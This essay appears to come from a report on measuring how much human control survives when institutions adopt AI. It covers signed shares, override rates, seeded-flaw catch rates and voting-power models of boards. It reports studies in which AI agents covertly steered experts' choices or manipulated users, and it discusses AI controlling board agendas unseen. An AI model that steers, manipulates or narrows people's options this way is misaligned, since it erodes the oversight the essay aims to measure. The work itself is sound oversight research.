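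The assessor mostly needs totals, so the institution can run the count on its own computers and release only the results. Yang and colleagues describe a process mining tool that similarly calculates locally and gives its language model information about the log instead of the raw entries. Totals can still identify people in small groups. If a team has only one member, its signed share is her personal record, so the assessor should combine small teams. The audit still requires someone to look at individual decisions, and that person shouldn't be the adjusters' manager.

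### Asking managers instead

Surveys and scoring systems are cheaper than logs and can cover many companies. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) proposes a scoring system for investors and executives that rates a firm on six dimensions, using sources such as public filings and interviews with managers. On one dimension, the "Decision Automation Rate", a firm scores 1 if people make all its recurring decisions and 9 if software fully automates more than 60 percent of them and has a way to handle exceptions.

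On this scale, a firm scores higher when people make fewer of its decisions. If the hypothetical insurer used no AI for claims in Year 1, it would have scored 1 that year and 9 in Year 3, with exception handling in place. The index averages the six scores, so that change alone would raise the insurer's overall rating by 1.3 points out of 10. The scale suits Barr's purpose of estimating how much value a firm could gain from AI, but someone worried about human control would have to treat a higher score as worse.

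The scale also changes what it measures partway up. A score of 5 means that AI recommends 20 to 40 percent of decisions, while a score of 9 refers to decisions that software makes by itself. A firm could use AI heavily for either without using it for the other. The top category is also so wide that a firm automating 61 percent of its decisions can get the same score as one automating 99 percent. Barr acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether two raters would give the same firm the same score.

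Espinal Maya proposes a 36-item questionnaire on how a workplace combines people and AI. It comes closer to measuring human control because one of its five dimensions is who holds the authority to decide. A firm where AI recommends everything but workers can overrule it could score well on that dimension. The questionnaire has not yet been tested in the field, and workers' right to overrule software doesn't show how often they use it.

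Managers may also not know the answer. If a survey asked a manager at the hypothetical insurer what share of claims people decide, the manager would probably look up the account report and answer 26 percent. That answer would repeat the log's error without including the log's audit. Surveys are better for what logs can't capture, such as unofficial AI use and decisions made in meetings.

Many surveys about business AI don't cover decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 74 percent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, while only 21 percent reported a mature way of governing them. These figures suggest demand for good logs will grow, but a company can use agents heavily for drafting and research without letting them settle any claims.

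### What companies disclose

Outsiders usually can't see the logs, so they depend on what companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgment of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest, 32 percent acknowledged none. They estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95 percent interval, 54 to 70 percent).

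The most relevant risk here is "loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI. Of the 100 largest companies, 4 percent acknowledged it, as did an estimated 0.4 percent of the largest 1,000. All the companies that acknowledged it were in the information sector, which covers software, telecommunications and media. None of the 39 finance and insurance companies in the sample mentioned it.

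A company that publishes nothing about a risk may still be managing it, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Companies can also mention a risk and do nothing about it. Acknowledging that AI might take over key decisions gives readers much less information than reporting how many it has taken over. Even when companies did discuss risks, they rarely described their countermeasures in enough detail for the researchers to match each one to a risk.

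Required reporting might change this. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions each year. Unlike emissions, however, decisions have no agreed unit. A useful rule would have to require each company to publish its definition of a decision, the count in each of the four classes, and the size and result of its audit. Without the audit requirement, two identical insurers could report signed shares of 26 and 20 percent because only one had checked its records, and that one would look worse.

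## Testing whether human approval changes anything

After the audit, the hypothetical insurer's log records that people signed 600,000 claims in Year 3, but no one can tell from it how many of those claims would have ended differently without the signature. That depends on how the signers respond to bad recommendations, and in ordinary work an assessor rarely knows which recommendations were bad.

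### Why the override rate misleads

The most obvious measure is the override rate, the fraction of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It's easy to calculate because many logs already hold both the recommendation and the final decision. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux lists how often people override AI among the trends he would watch.

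But an override rate of 3 percent can come from an excellent system or from reviewers who hardly look.

| Per 100,000 recommendations | Excellent software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound recommendations | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Unsound ones that reviewers stop | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Override rate | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Unsound ones that take effect | 0 | 17,000 |

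Let u be the fraction of recommendations that are unsound, c the fraction of unsound recommendations that reviewers reject, and f the fraction of sound recommendations that they reject. The override rate is then uc + (1 − u)f, so knowing it isn't enough to determine all three values.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 10 to 3 percent, the software may have improved, or reviewers may have got tired of questioning its recommendations. Setting a target makes the rate even less informative, because staff who must override 5 percent of recommendations can meet the target by reversing a few at random.

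An assessor should first check for approval steps that couldn't change anything even with a perfect reviewer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) requires, among other things, that the reviewer have an independent basis for judgment and that a refusal stop the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the request is only a notification, and that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. At the hypothetical insurer, an assessor could reject ten dummy claims and see whether the payment system still tries to pay them.

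If the "reject" button works, four tests can show whether people use it well. The estimates below assume that each file takes half an hour in the second test and 16 minutes in the last two.

| Test | What the assessor does | Cost at the hypothetical insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Measures how long reviewers spend on each file | A few days of an analyst's time |
| Judgment first | Has reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice | 500 staff hours for 1,000 files |
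| Random recommendation | Varies the advice on comparable files and compares the decisions | 107 staff hours for 400 files, plus choosing them |
| Seeded flaws | Plants known errors and counts how many reviewers stop | 53 staff hours for 200 files, plus perhaps 600 to write them |

### Time spent per decision

Review time is most useful as an upper limit on how many claims reviewers could have judged on their contents. If nobody can read one of the hypothetical insurer's files in under three minutes, and 40 percent of approvals take less than that, then nobody judged those 240,000 claims on their contents. The assessor needs the whole distribution of review times, because the 16-minute average would not show this.

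The best-known example is PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that the news organization ProPublica reported on in March 2023. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it, and passed mismatches to the company's doctors, who could reject them in batches. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

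Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool that checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures against Cigna's published coverage policies and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said PxDx denied nobody care, because the review came after treatment. Patients in California sued in 2023, arguing that they were entitled to individual review by a doctor and that Cigna had skipped it. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

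Cigna's reply and the 1.2-second figure can both be accurate. If the list was medically sound, most of the denials may have been correct, and any human control came from the people who wrote the list. The doctors' approval would still have added almost nothing, because 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to open a patient's file and find an exception the list missed.

Long review times prove much less, because a file can be open without anyone reading it, and an incomplete summary can mislead even a careful reader.

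### Recording a judgment before the advice

In the second test, reviewers see the original file without the AI's recommendation or summary and write down what they would decide. They then see the recommendation and make a final decision. The informative cases are those where the reviewer's first judgment differs from the recommendation. If this happens in 10 percent of 1,000 files, the assessor has 100 such cases and can count how often reviewers switch to the AI's recommendation.

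Reviewers who defer to the software aren't necessarily making a mistake, since it may have detected something they missed. They are using it as intended if their own judgment was wrong, and deferring is a problem only if they were right. A panel of experienced adjusters therefore has to decide the right answer in those 100 cases, which adds to the cost.

People also change their minds without any advice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of view.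 Rating a research idea is less clearly defined than judging a claim, so adjusters may be more consistent. The assessor should still measure how often reviewers change their decision when the AI agrees with them, or when they get no advice, and subtract that rate from the result.

Reviewers who have written down their own view may defend it harder than those who read the recommendation first, so the test probably understates how much reviewers defer in ordinary work. That also makes the procedure useful as a safeguard. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. At half an hour per claim, doing this for all 600,000 signed claims would take the hypothetical insurer 300,000 hours, nearly twice what its staff have. It could therefore use the procedure only on a sample or on the most serious claims.

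### Changing the recommendation at random

The third test checks whether decisions follow the recommendation when nothing else differs. The assessor takes comparable files, randomly assigns each one advice to pay or advice to deny, and compares the decisions. If reviewers pay 80 percent of the claims with advice to pay and 30 percent of those with advice to deny, the advice changed the payment rate by 50 percentage points.

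Doing this with live claims would mean giving reviewers advice that might lead them to deny someone a fair payment. The hypothetical insurer could instead use copies of closed claims on which experienced adjusters had disagreed. Researchers can randomize more freely when every option is harmless. For example, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an eBook and randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored without telling the participants.

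Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin ran such a test on professionals and published it in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the 61 participants were analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory program for its members. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

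The task included four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes one of them, whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers flipped a coin to pick the option that each agent would favor and didn't tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

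The analysts chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The rate ranged from 81 percent for the choice of which farms to include to 92 percent for the choice of productivity measure, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. The relevant comparison is between analysts whose agents favored opposite options. If agents favor each option half the time, switching an agent from one option to the other raises the share of analysts who choose the new one by 2 × 0.86 − 1, or 72 percentage points.

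Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They then switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. The judgment-first test needs a baseline like the 6 percent.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favored the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for this effect before adjustment and 0.069 in the researchers' main model, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that analysts could by then compare calculated results with a set threshold, a productivity gain of 3 to 4 percent. The agent may already have influenced those results through the earlier choices.

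Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86 percent figure as a reason to doubt that formal approval means a human decision. The figure is good evidence that agents can steer experts, but it doesn't measure ratification, because both options were reasonable and no analyst had an unsound proposal to reject. Analysts can be persuaded by a good argument and still use their own judgment. The researchers also deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than usual and tested only one task.

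The trial also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better alone. Those with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for the others, and three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The 11 had chosen not to use an agent and had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

Randomization would also help answer the legal question of how strongly a bank relied on a credit score, which was central to the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling. The court reasoned that applicants would have had no effective protection if the score had counted only as preparation, since the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain the score. But a record of rejecting nearly everyone with a poor score, like an override rate, can't show how much the bank relied on the score,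 because a bank that carefully examined every applicant's income and debts might have rejected the same people.

An assessor could give loan officers copies of old applications with the score raised on a random half. If officers accept far more of the applicants with raised scores, the score is determining the outcome, whereas if they reject both groups about equally often, they are relying on the rest of the file. The ruling doesn't require such an experiment, but it would be about the best evidence a bank could offer that its staff make the decisions.

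### Why asking the reviewers doesn't work

Reviewers often can't tell how much the software influences them, so asking them is less reliable than running a test, though much easier. In Anthropic's trial, 77 percent of analysts reused their agent's arguments in at least one explanation, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15 percent explicitly credited the AI. Fifty-two percent thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as they had influenced those who thought the agent's judgment had counted more.

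Other experiments point the same way:

- The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study that gave real estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents relied on those prices as heavily as students did, but they largely denied it and the students didn't.
- *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 233 people to neutral or covertly manipulative AI agents. Participants rated the agents similarly, so their ratings wouldn't have exposed the manipulation.
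- In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants clearly noticed that an AI adviser was using personal details about them, and their rankings still moved toward its preferences.

The last result suggests that warning staff about the software's influence won't be enough. Their satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether that influence is harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

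Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, and it is clearest when the machine's advice is bad. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. People answered hard questions, could always say they didn't know, and saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The result is more worrying for reviewers who see only the AI's summary than for an adjuster who has a file, because the participants had little besides the suggestion to go on.

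Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from doing worse with an automated aid. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people is a small group, but an institution that exempts its senior staff from testing assumes that their expertise protects them, and this study contradicts that assumption.

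People do resist an agent's advice in some conditions. Analysts who formed a view before the agent argued kept it in 40 percent of disagreements, and the final recommendation, the one with a numerical standard, changed least. Both results suggest that reviewers are more likely to resist when they have something to compare the advice with. However, Anthropic's agents never gave plainly bad advice, so the trial can't show how many analysts would have stopped it.

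### Planting known flaws

The seeded-flaw test directly measures whether human approval changes anything. Someone plants errors among the proposals that reviewers see, and the catch rate is the fraction of those errors the reviewers stop. Pistillo and colleagues propose the test for AI companies, where people review only a tiny part of what AI agents do, and cite two American precedents.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch and records how often they notice. Missing a fictitious weapon endangers nobody. But an agency can run such tests without learning from them, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the TSA to make sure that its test data were complete and fully used.

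Regulators require clinical laboratories to process test samples alongside real patients' samples, without telling them the correct results, and laboratories that do badly face sanctions. Staff have to handle the test samples like any others, but they usually know which ones they are because an outside program sends them. The test is therefore a better measure of a laboratory's ability than of how careful it usually is, so airport screening is the closer model for an insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers pay attention.

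Suppose the hypothetical insurer plants 200 flaws each year.

| Hypothetical insurer | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws that reviewers stop | 140 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 70 percent | 15 percent |
| 95 percent interval for the catch rate | 63 to 76 percent | 11 to 21 percent |
| Signed share | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| Tested human share | 70 percent | 3 percent |

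The tested human share is the signed share multiplied by the catch rate, so in Year 3 it is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percent. It is a working measure, not an established one. It estimates the chance that a person would stop an unsound decision before it took effect, if unsound decisions are equally common among signed and unsigned claims. The interval for the catch rate puts the Year 3 figure between about 2 and 4 percent. Uncertainty in the audit's estimate of the signed share adds little to this range.

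The tested human share fell by a factor of about 23. Fewer signatures account for a factor of five, and the lower catch rate accounts for the remaining factor of nearly five. An assessor who only counted signatures would have reported a fall from 100 to 20 percent and missed the fall in the catch rate.

The catch rate also helps interpret the override rate. If reviewers stop 15 percent of unsound recommendations, never reject sound ones and override 3 percent of all recommendations, then 0.03/0.15, or 20 percent, must be unsound. This matches the poor software in the earlier table. If they also wrongly reject 1 percent of sound recommendations, the estimate falls to (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.15 − 0.01), or about 14 percent. Either figure would be a good reason to investigate the software.

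A lower tested human share doesn't by itself mean that claimants are worse off. Suppose 10 percent of proposals in Year 1 were unsound and reviewers stopped 70 percent of those, so 3 percent of claims were decided wrongly. In Year 3, reviewers stop only 3 percent of unsound proposals, but claimants would still do as well as before if the software made unsound proposals on no more than about 3.1 percent of claims. They would depend on the software staying that good, since reviewers would catch very little if it got worse.

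### Getting more from the same reviewers

Requiring more signatures could lower the tested human share. If the hypothetical insurer required a human signature on each of its 3,000,000 claims, its 100 people would have 3.2 minutes per claim. The signed share would return to 100 percent, but if the catch rate dropped to 2 percent, the tested human share would also be 2 percent, lower than before.

Reviewers might do more good by signing fewer claims. At the old 48 minutes per claim, the same 100 people could sign 200,000 claims, or 6.7 percent. If the extra time restored the 70 percent catch rate, the tested human share would rise to 4.7 percent. But the catch rate may also have fallen because staff lost skills or came to trust the software. To test whether more time helps, the insurer could give it to a random half of its reviewers, using the same seeded files for everyone.

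### What the seeded-flaw test assumes

The test's main assumption is that planted errors resemble real ones. Suppose 100 of the 200 planted errors are obvious, such as a payment to the wrong policyholder, and 100 are subtle, such as a denial that misreads an exclusion. Reviewers stop 28 of the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones, for the catch rate of 15 percent. If nine in ten real errors are subtle, the catch rate for real errors is 0.1 × 28 percent + 0.9 × 2 percent, or 4.6 percent. The tested human share would then be about 0.9 percent instead of 3 percent.

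The best source of realistic flaws is the institution's own past mistakes, such as denials that claimants overturned on appeal. The assessor can change the names and dates but keep the mix of error types. To compare results over time, the assessor also needs kinds of flaws that could occur in both years. For example, a misread exclusion might have appeared in a colleague's draft in Year 1 and would appear in the software's recommendation in Year 3.

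The test also assumes that reviewers don't know which files are tests. People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. Staff will talk if 200 flawed files arrive in one week. Spread over a year, those files would be one in 3,000 of the 600,000 signed claims, or two per reviewer. The insurer can be fairer to its staff, and may keep them more alert, by telling them that testing goes on all year without saying which files are tests. That extra alertness is part of their normal work as long as the testing never stops.

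Planting too many flaws would inflate the catch rate, because a reviewer who finds something wrong every hour will look harder than one who finds something wrong every month.

Reviewers can also stop a flawed file by luck. Someone who rejects 15 percent of all files without reading them would catch about 15 percent of the flawed ones, so the assessor has to compare the catch rate with how often reviewers reject sound files. At an overall override rate of 3 percent, luck can't explain most of the 30 catches at the hypothetical insurer. The assessor should also ask for the reason behind each rejection and count only those that identify the planted error.

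Whoever plants the flaws has to make sure that none of them takes effect. Using invented claimants and blocking their payments is safer than altering a real person's file, where a missed flaw could lead to a wrongful denial. The person planting the flaws should also work outside the claims department, because a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate has a reason to plant easy ones.

The results describe the group and can't be used to rank individual reviewers fairly. A reviewer with the average Year 3 catch rate of 15 percent would miss both flaws in her files 72 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and her score would then match that of someone who never reads a file. If managers punish people for misses, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting more sound claims.

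Multiplying the catch rate by the signed share adds two assumptions: that flaws are spread evenly over claims, and that every claim counts equally. If the software sends difficult claims to people, the fifth they sign might contain half of all flaws, and reviewers would stop 7.5 percent of all flaws instead of 3 percent. People also sign for 60 percent of the money but only 10 percent of the claims where a denial would do severe harm. At the same catch rate, they would stop 9 percent of flaws weighted by claim value, but 1.5 percent of flaws in the severe-harm claims. Reviewers may also read large claims more carefully, which the assessor can check by planting flaws in claims of every size.

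The measure leaves out the control that people exercise through appeals and rule changes. It also leaves out errors that nobody at the institution recognizes as errors, because nobody there would think to plant them. Claimants' lawyers, patient groups and former adjusters could suggest some of these, and an assessor who asks them before writing the 200 flaws will probably get a lower catch rate.

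## Measuring human power on boards and committees

The hypothetical insurer's board passed only 12 rule changes in Year 3, too few to hide the 200 planted errors of a seeded-flaw test. But boards and committees decide by vote, so an assessor can use the voting rules to calculate how much each member's vote could affect the outcome.

### Coleman's three measures

*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* (Leech 2002) sets out Coleman's formulas for the power of a body and of its members. A body with n members can split into yes and no votes in 2ⁿ ways. Let w be the number of splits in which the yes side has enough votes to act. Let h be the number of those splits in which the proposal would fail if one particular member switched from yes to no.

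- The body's power to act is w/2ⁿ, the fraction of all splits that lead to action.
- A member's power to prevent action is h/w, the fraction of successful votes that she could have stopped.
- Her power to initiate action is h/(2ⁿ − w), the fraction of failed votes that she could have turned into successes.

A five-member board can split its votes in 32 ways. Under majority rule, proposals pass in 16 of them (ten with three yes votes, five with four and one with five), so the board's power to act is 16/32, or 0.5. A director's yes vote is indispensable when exactly two of her four colleagues also vote yes, which happens in six of the 16 passing splits. Her power to prevent action is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. Her power to initiate action is the same, because switching her vote from no to yes would pass the proposal in six of the 16 failing splits.

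The two powers differ when the rules require more than a majority. If the board needed four votes out of five, each director's power to prevent would rise to 4/6, or 0.67, and her power to initiate would fall to 4/26, or 0.15. Leech describes the extreme case of the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions require 85 percent of the votes. The United States can block any of them alone but has almost no power to initiate one. In 1943, when the Americans were asking for a high threshold, John Maynard Keynes warned that it would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them.

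The formulas treat every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin, because they describe only what the rules allow. Real directors usually vote yes. If each of the hypothetical insurer's directors independently voted yes 95 percent of the time, a given director could change the outcome in only about 1.4 percent of votes, compared with 37.5 percent under the coin-toss assumption.

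### When directors follow the same AI system

Suppose two of the five directors always vote as one AI system recommends. An assessor can treat them as a single bloc with two votes, which leaves four participants and 16 possible splits. Proposals pass in eight of these: seven in which at least one other director joins the bloc, and one in which the other three directors outvote it. The bloc is indispensable in six of the eight, while each of the other directors is indispensable in only two.

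| Five-seat board, majority rule | Power to act | AI bloc's power to prevent | Each other director's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the AI | 0.5 | No bloc | 0.375 |
| Two directors follow it | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three directors follow it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A board can reach decisions as easily as before while its members have less influence over them. If three of five directors follow the software, the other two can't affect any outcome. A regulator who checked only whether the board was still reaching decisions would not notice this loss of influence.

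The arithmetic would be the same if the two directors always followed the chair. But people who vote as a bloc usually know it, whereas directors who separately ask the same AI system for advice may not realize they have formed one. No one can detect the bloc from the votes either, as long as every director votes yes.

Coleman found that coalitions within a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how restrictive the coalitions' internal rules are. If three directors agreed to support a proposal only when all three favored it, the board would act in one case in eight instead of one in two.

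Requiring four votes would make it harder for an AI bloc to pass measures but easier for it to block them. With two directors following the AI, the bloc's power to initiate would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, because it would need two of the other three directors. Its power to prevent would rise to 1, since the other three couldn't reach four votes without it. The higher threshold helps if the danger is that the AI will push through bad rules, but makes things worse if the people on the board may one day need to switch off the claims software against the AI's advice.

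According to Leech, Coleman later multiplied a member's voting power within an institution by the institution's voting power in the larger body to which it belongs, in a 1973 article. Suppose the hypothetical insurer votes in an industry association with a voting power of 0.4. A director's influence over the association is then 0.375 × 0.4, or 0.15. If two of her colleagues start following the AI, her power on the board falls by a third, to 0.25. If growth also raises the insurer's power in the association to 0.6, her influence there is 0.25 × 0.6, which is still 0.15, so the product doesn't show her loss of power on the board.

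Leech declined to apply this model to society as a whole because society has no voting rule precise enough to analyze. The model works only where the larger body votes, so it does not cover most of what an insurer does to its claimants.

### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, describes decisions in terms of the groups that can settle them. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who together can settle the outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a five-person board that decides by majority, any three directors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

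Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. People can lose their place in a decision, AI systems can gain one, or AI systems can control which options reach the people who decide. The table applies these ideas to a small board.

| Board, deciding by majority | Minimal coalitions | Participants in the smallest | Minimal coalitions that include AI |
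|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, after two seats are abolished | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four people and one AI system | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Five people, two of whom follow one AI system | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Five people, three of whom follow one AI system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five people choosing among options that AI selected | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The RAND metrics and Coleman's can disagree because Coleman's measure each participant's influence, while the size of the smallest coalition measures how many people have to agree. When the board abolishes two seats, each remaining director's power to prevent action rises from 0.375 to 0.5, even though two people can now make decisions that used to require three.

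The board with three directors who follow AI software has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In his RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover from it: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. The first reason is weak for a company board, because the three directors can stop following the software at any meeting and shareholders can replace them. The other two apply to a company much as they do to a society.

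An institution can have a single minimal coalition without using AI. Henry Ford's company had one, and so does any company with a majority shareholder who can replace the board at will. The economist Kenneth Arrow's best-known theorem predicts the same result for a whole class of procedures. As *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) summarizes it, if a group must always produce a complete and consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to the rest, then one member's ranking always prevails. Real boards avoid this by breaking one of the conditions. Majority voting, for instance, doesn't always produce a consistent ranking.

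People can still hold power when there is only one minimal coalition. If a company's rules required the consent of the chair and an AI system, and nobody else, those two would form the only minimal coalition, and the chair could block any decision. An assessor who finds a single minimal coalition should therefore report who belongs to it and what each member could block.

The larger difficulty is that most company decisions never come to a vote. The hypothetical insurer settles each claim through one adjuster or one piece of software, so every claim has a decisive coalition of one, and counting the human coalitions gives the same figure as the signed share. Boards also often settle matters by consensus and vote only to record the result. In these cases the assessor has to judge who could have changed the outcome before counting any coalitions. The minimum levels of human participation that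 Moon and Boudreaux recommend would depend on the same judgment. RAND is developing "agency audits" that might eventually provide a standard procedure.

### Control over the options

The first and last rows of the RAND table are identical, so counting the coalitions on a board doesn't detect agenda control. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and says it would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded.

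Suppose the hypothetical insurer can afford to extend its coverage to one more kind of damage, and its directors rank the options like this.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Floods | Burst pipes | Storms |
| Two | Burst pipes | Storms | Floods |
| One | Storms | Floods | Burst pipes |

If the board paper offers only floods and burst pipes, floods win by three votes to two. If it offers only burst pipes and storms, burst pipes win four to one, and if it offers only storms and floods, storms win three to two. Whoever writes the paper can therefore make any of the three win, without misstating a fact, by leaving out the option that would beat it, and every director will still have voted freely.

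The agenda's author has this much control only when the directors disagree in an unusual pattern. If four of the five directors ranked floods first, the author could keep floods from winning only by leaving them off the agenda, and a director would probably ask why they were missing. Agenda control is weakest where directors already know what they want and can put it to a vote themselves.

Coleman's measures can capture part of the drafting software's power over a board if the assessor counts the software as a participant. If nothing reaches the five directors unless the software proposes it, a decision needs the software and at least three directors. The six participants can split between yes and no in 64 ways, and a decision passes in 16 of them. Each director's power to prevent is still 6/16, or 0.375, but her power to initiate falls from 0.375 to 6/48, or 0.125. The software's power to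 prevent is 1. The directors can block proposals as well as before, but they have lost most of their ability to get their own adopted. The calculation leaves out the influence the software has through how it words and compares the options it presents.

### What the minutes can prove

The hypothetical insurer's board amended none of 12 rule changes. If the board has probability r of amending each draft, the chance of 12 votes without an amendment is (1 − r)¹². This falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.22, so the record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a board that amends up to about 22 percent of drafts, which could be a fairly active board.

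Splitting the votes by who wrote the draft helps even less. Nine unamended AI drafts are compatible with an amendment rate of up to 28 percent, and three unamended human drafts with a rate of up to 63 percent, so the minutes can't show whether the directors treat the two differently. Bringing the upper limit below 5 percent would take 59 consecutive votes without an amendment, or almost five years at the insurer's pace.

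Even a precise amendment rate would be an ambiguous measure of directors' power. The rate can be low because directors persuaded management to rewrite drafts before the meeting, or high because they made trivial corrections to every draft. An assessor should look for evidence from before the vote.

| Evidence | Sign of human control | Sign of ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Options rejected before the meeting | A person rejected them and recorded why | Software discarded them and kept no list |
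| Successive versions of a draft | The substance changed after directors or managers commented | The final text matches the software's first draft |
| Source of the figures | Staff tested the rule on old claims independently | The drafting software supplied the only forecast |
| Deferred and withdrawn items | Directors sent proposals back and got different ones | Every item passed at the first meeting |
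| Origin of proposals | Directors put some items on the agenda themselves | Every item came from the drafting software |

The assessor can also test the effect of the drafting directly. For each of the 12 rule changes, the assessor has the software produce the alternatives it considered, removes any mark of which one it recommended, and asks the directors to choose again. If they prefer a discarded option in four of the 12 cases, the drafting may have determined about a third of the outcomes, though with so few cases the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 61 percent. Because directors sometimes change their minds anyway, the assessor also needs a comparison group of rule changes for which they see only the original options again.

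### How boards used AI in late 2026

By late 2026, boards were mostly using AI to prepare for decisions. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says AI mainly summarizes papers and tidies minutes. She adds that some boards have reportedly used it to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. A director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions has AI argue against every deal.

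Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge that it uses an AI agent to support its board. Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyze material before meetings. The agent would have some control over the agenda if they adopted its plans unchanged, but very little if they used it to check their own plans for omissions.

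Surveys suggest that boards are widely interested in AI, but they don't measure how many decisions AI makes. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, Scandinavia and the Middle East. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 98 percent had discussed involving AI in board decisions. The total consists of 49 percent who had reached what Chandler calls the implementation stage, 34 percent who had discussed AI without proposing specific changes, and 15 percent who had left any action to management.

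The 49 percent figure counts boards that were still working out how to divide decisions between people and AI, not boards that had handed decisions over. Chandler says these boards were discussing which parts of their decision-making to delegate to AI, whereas Birchall describes the same group as reviewing which decisions people should keep.

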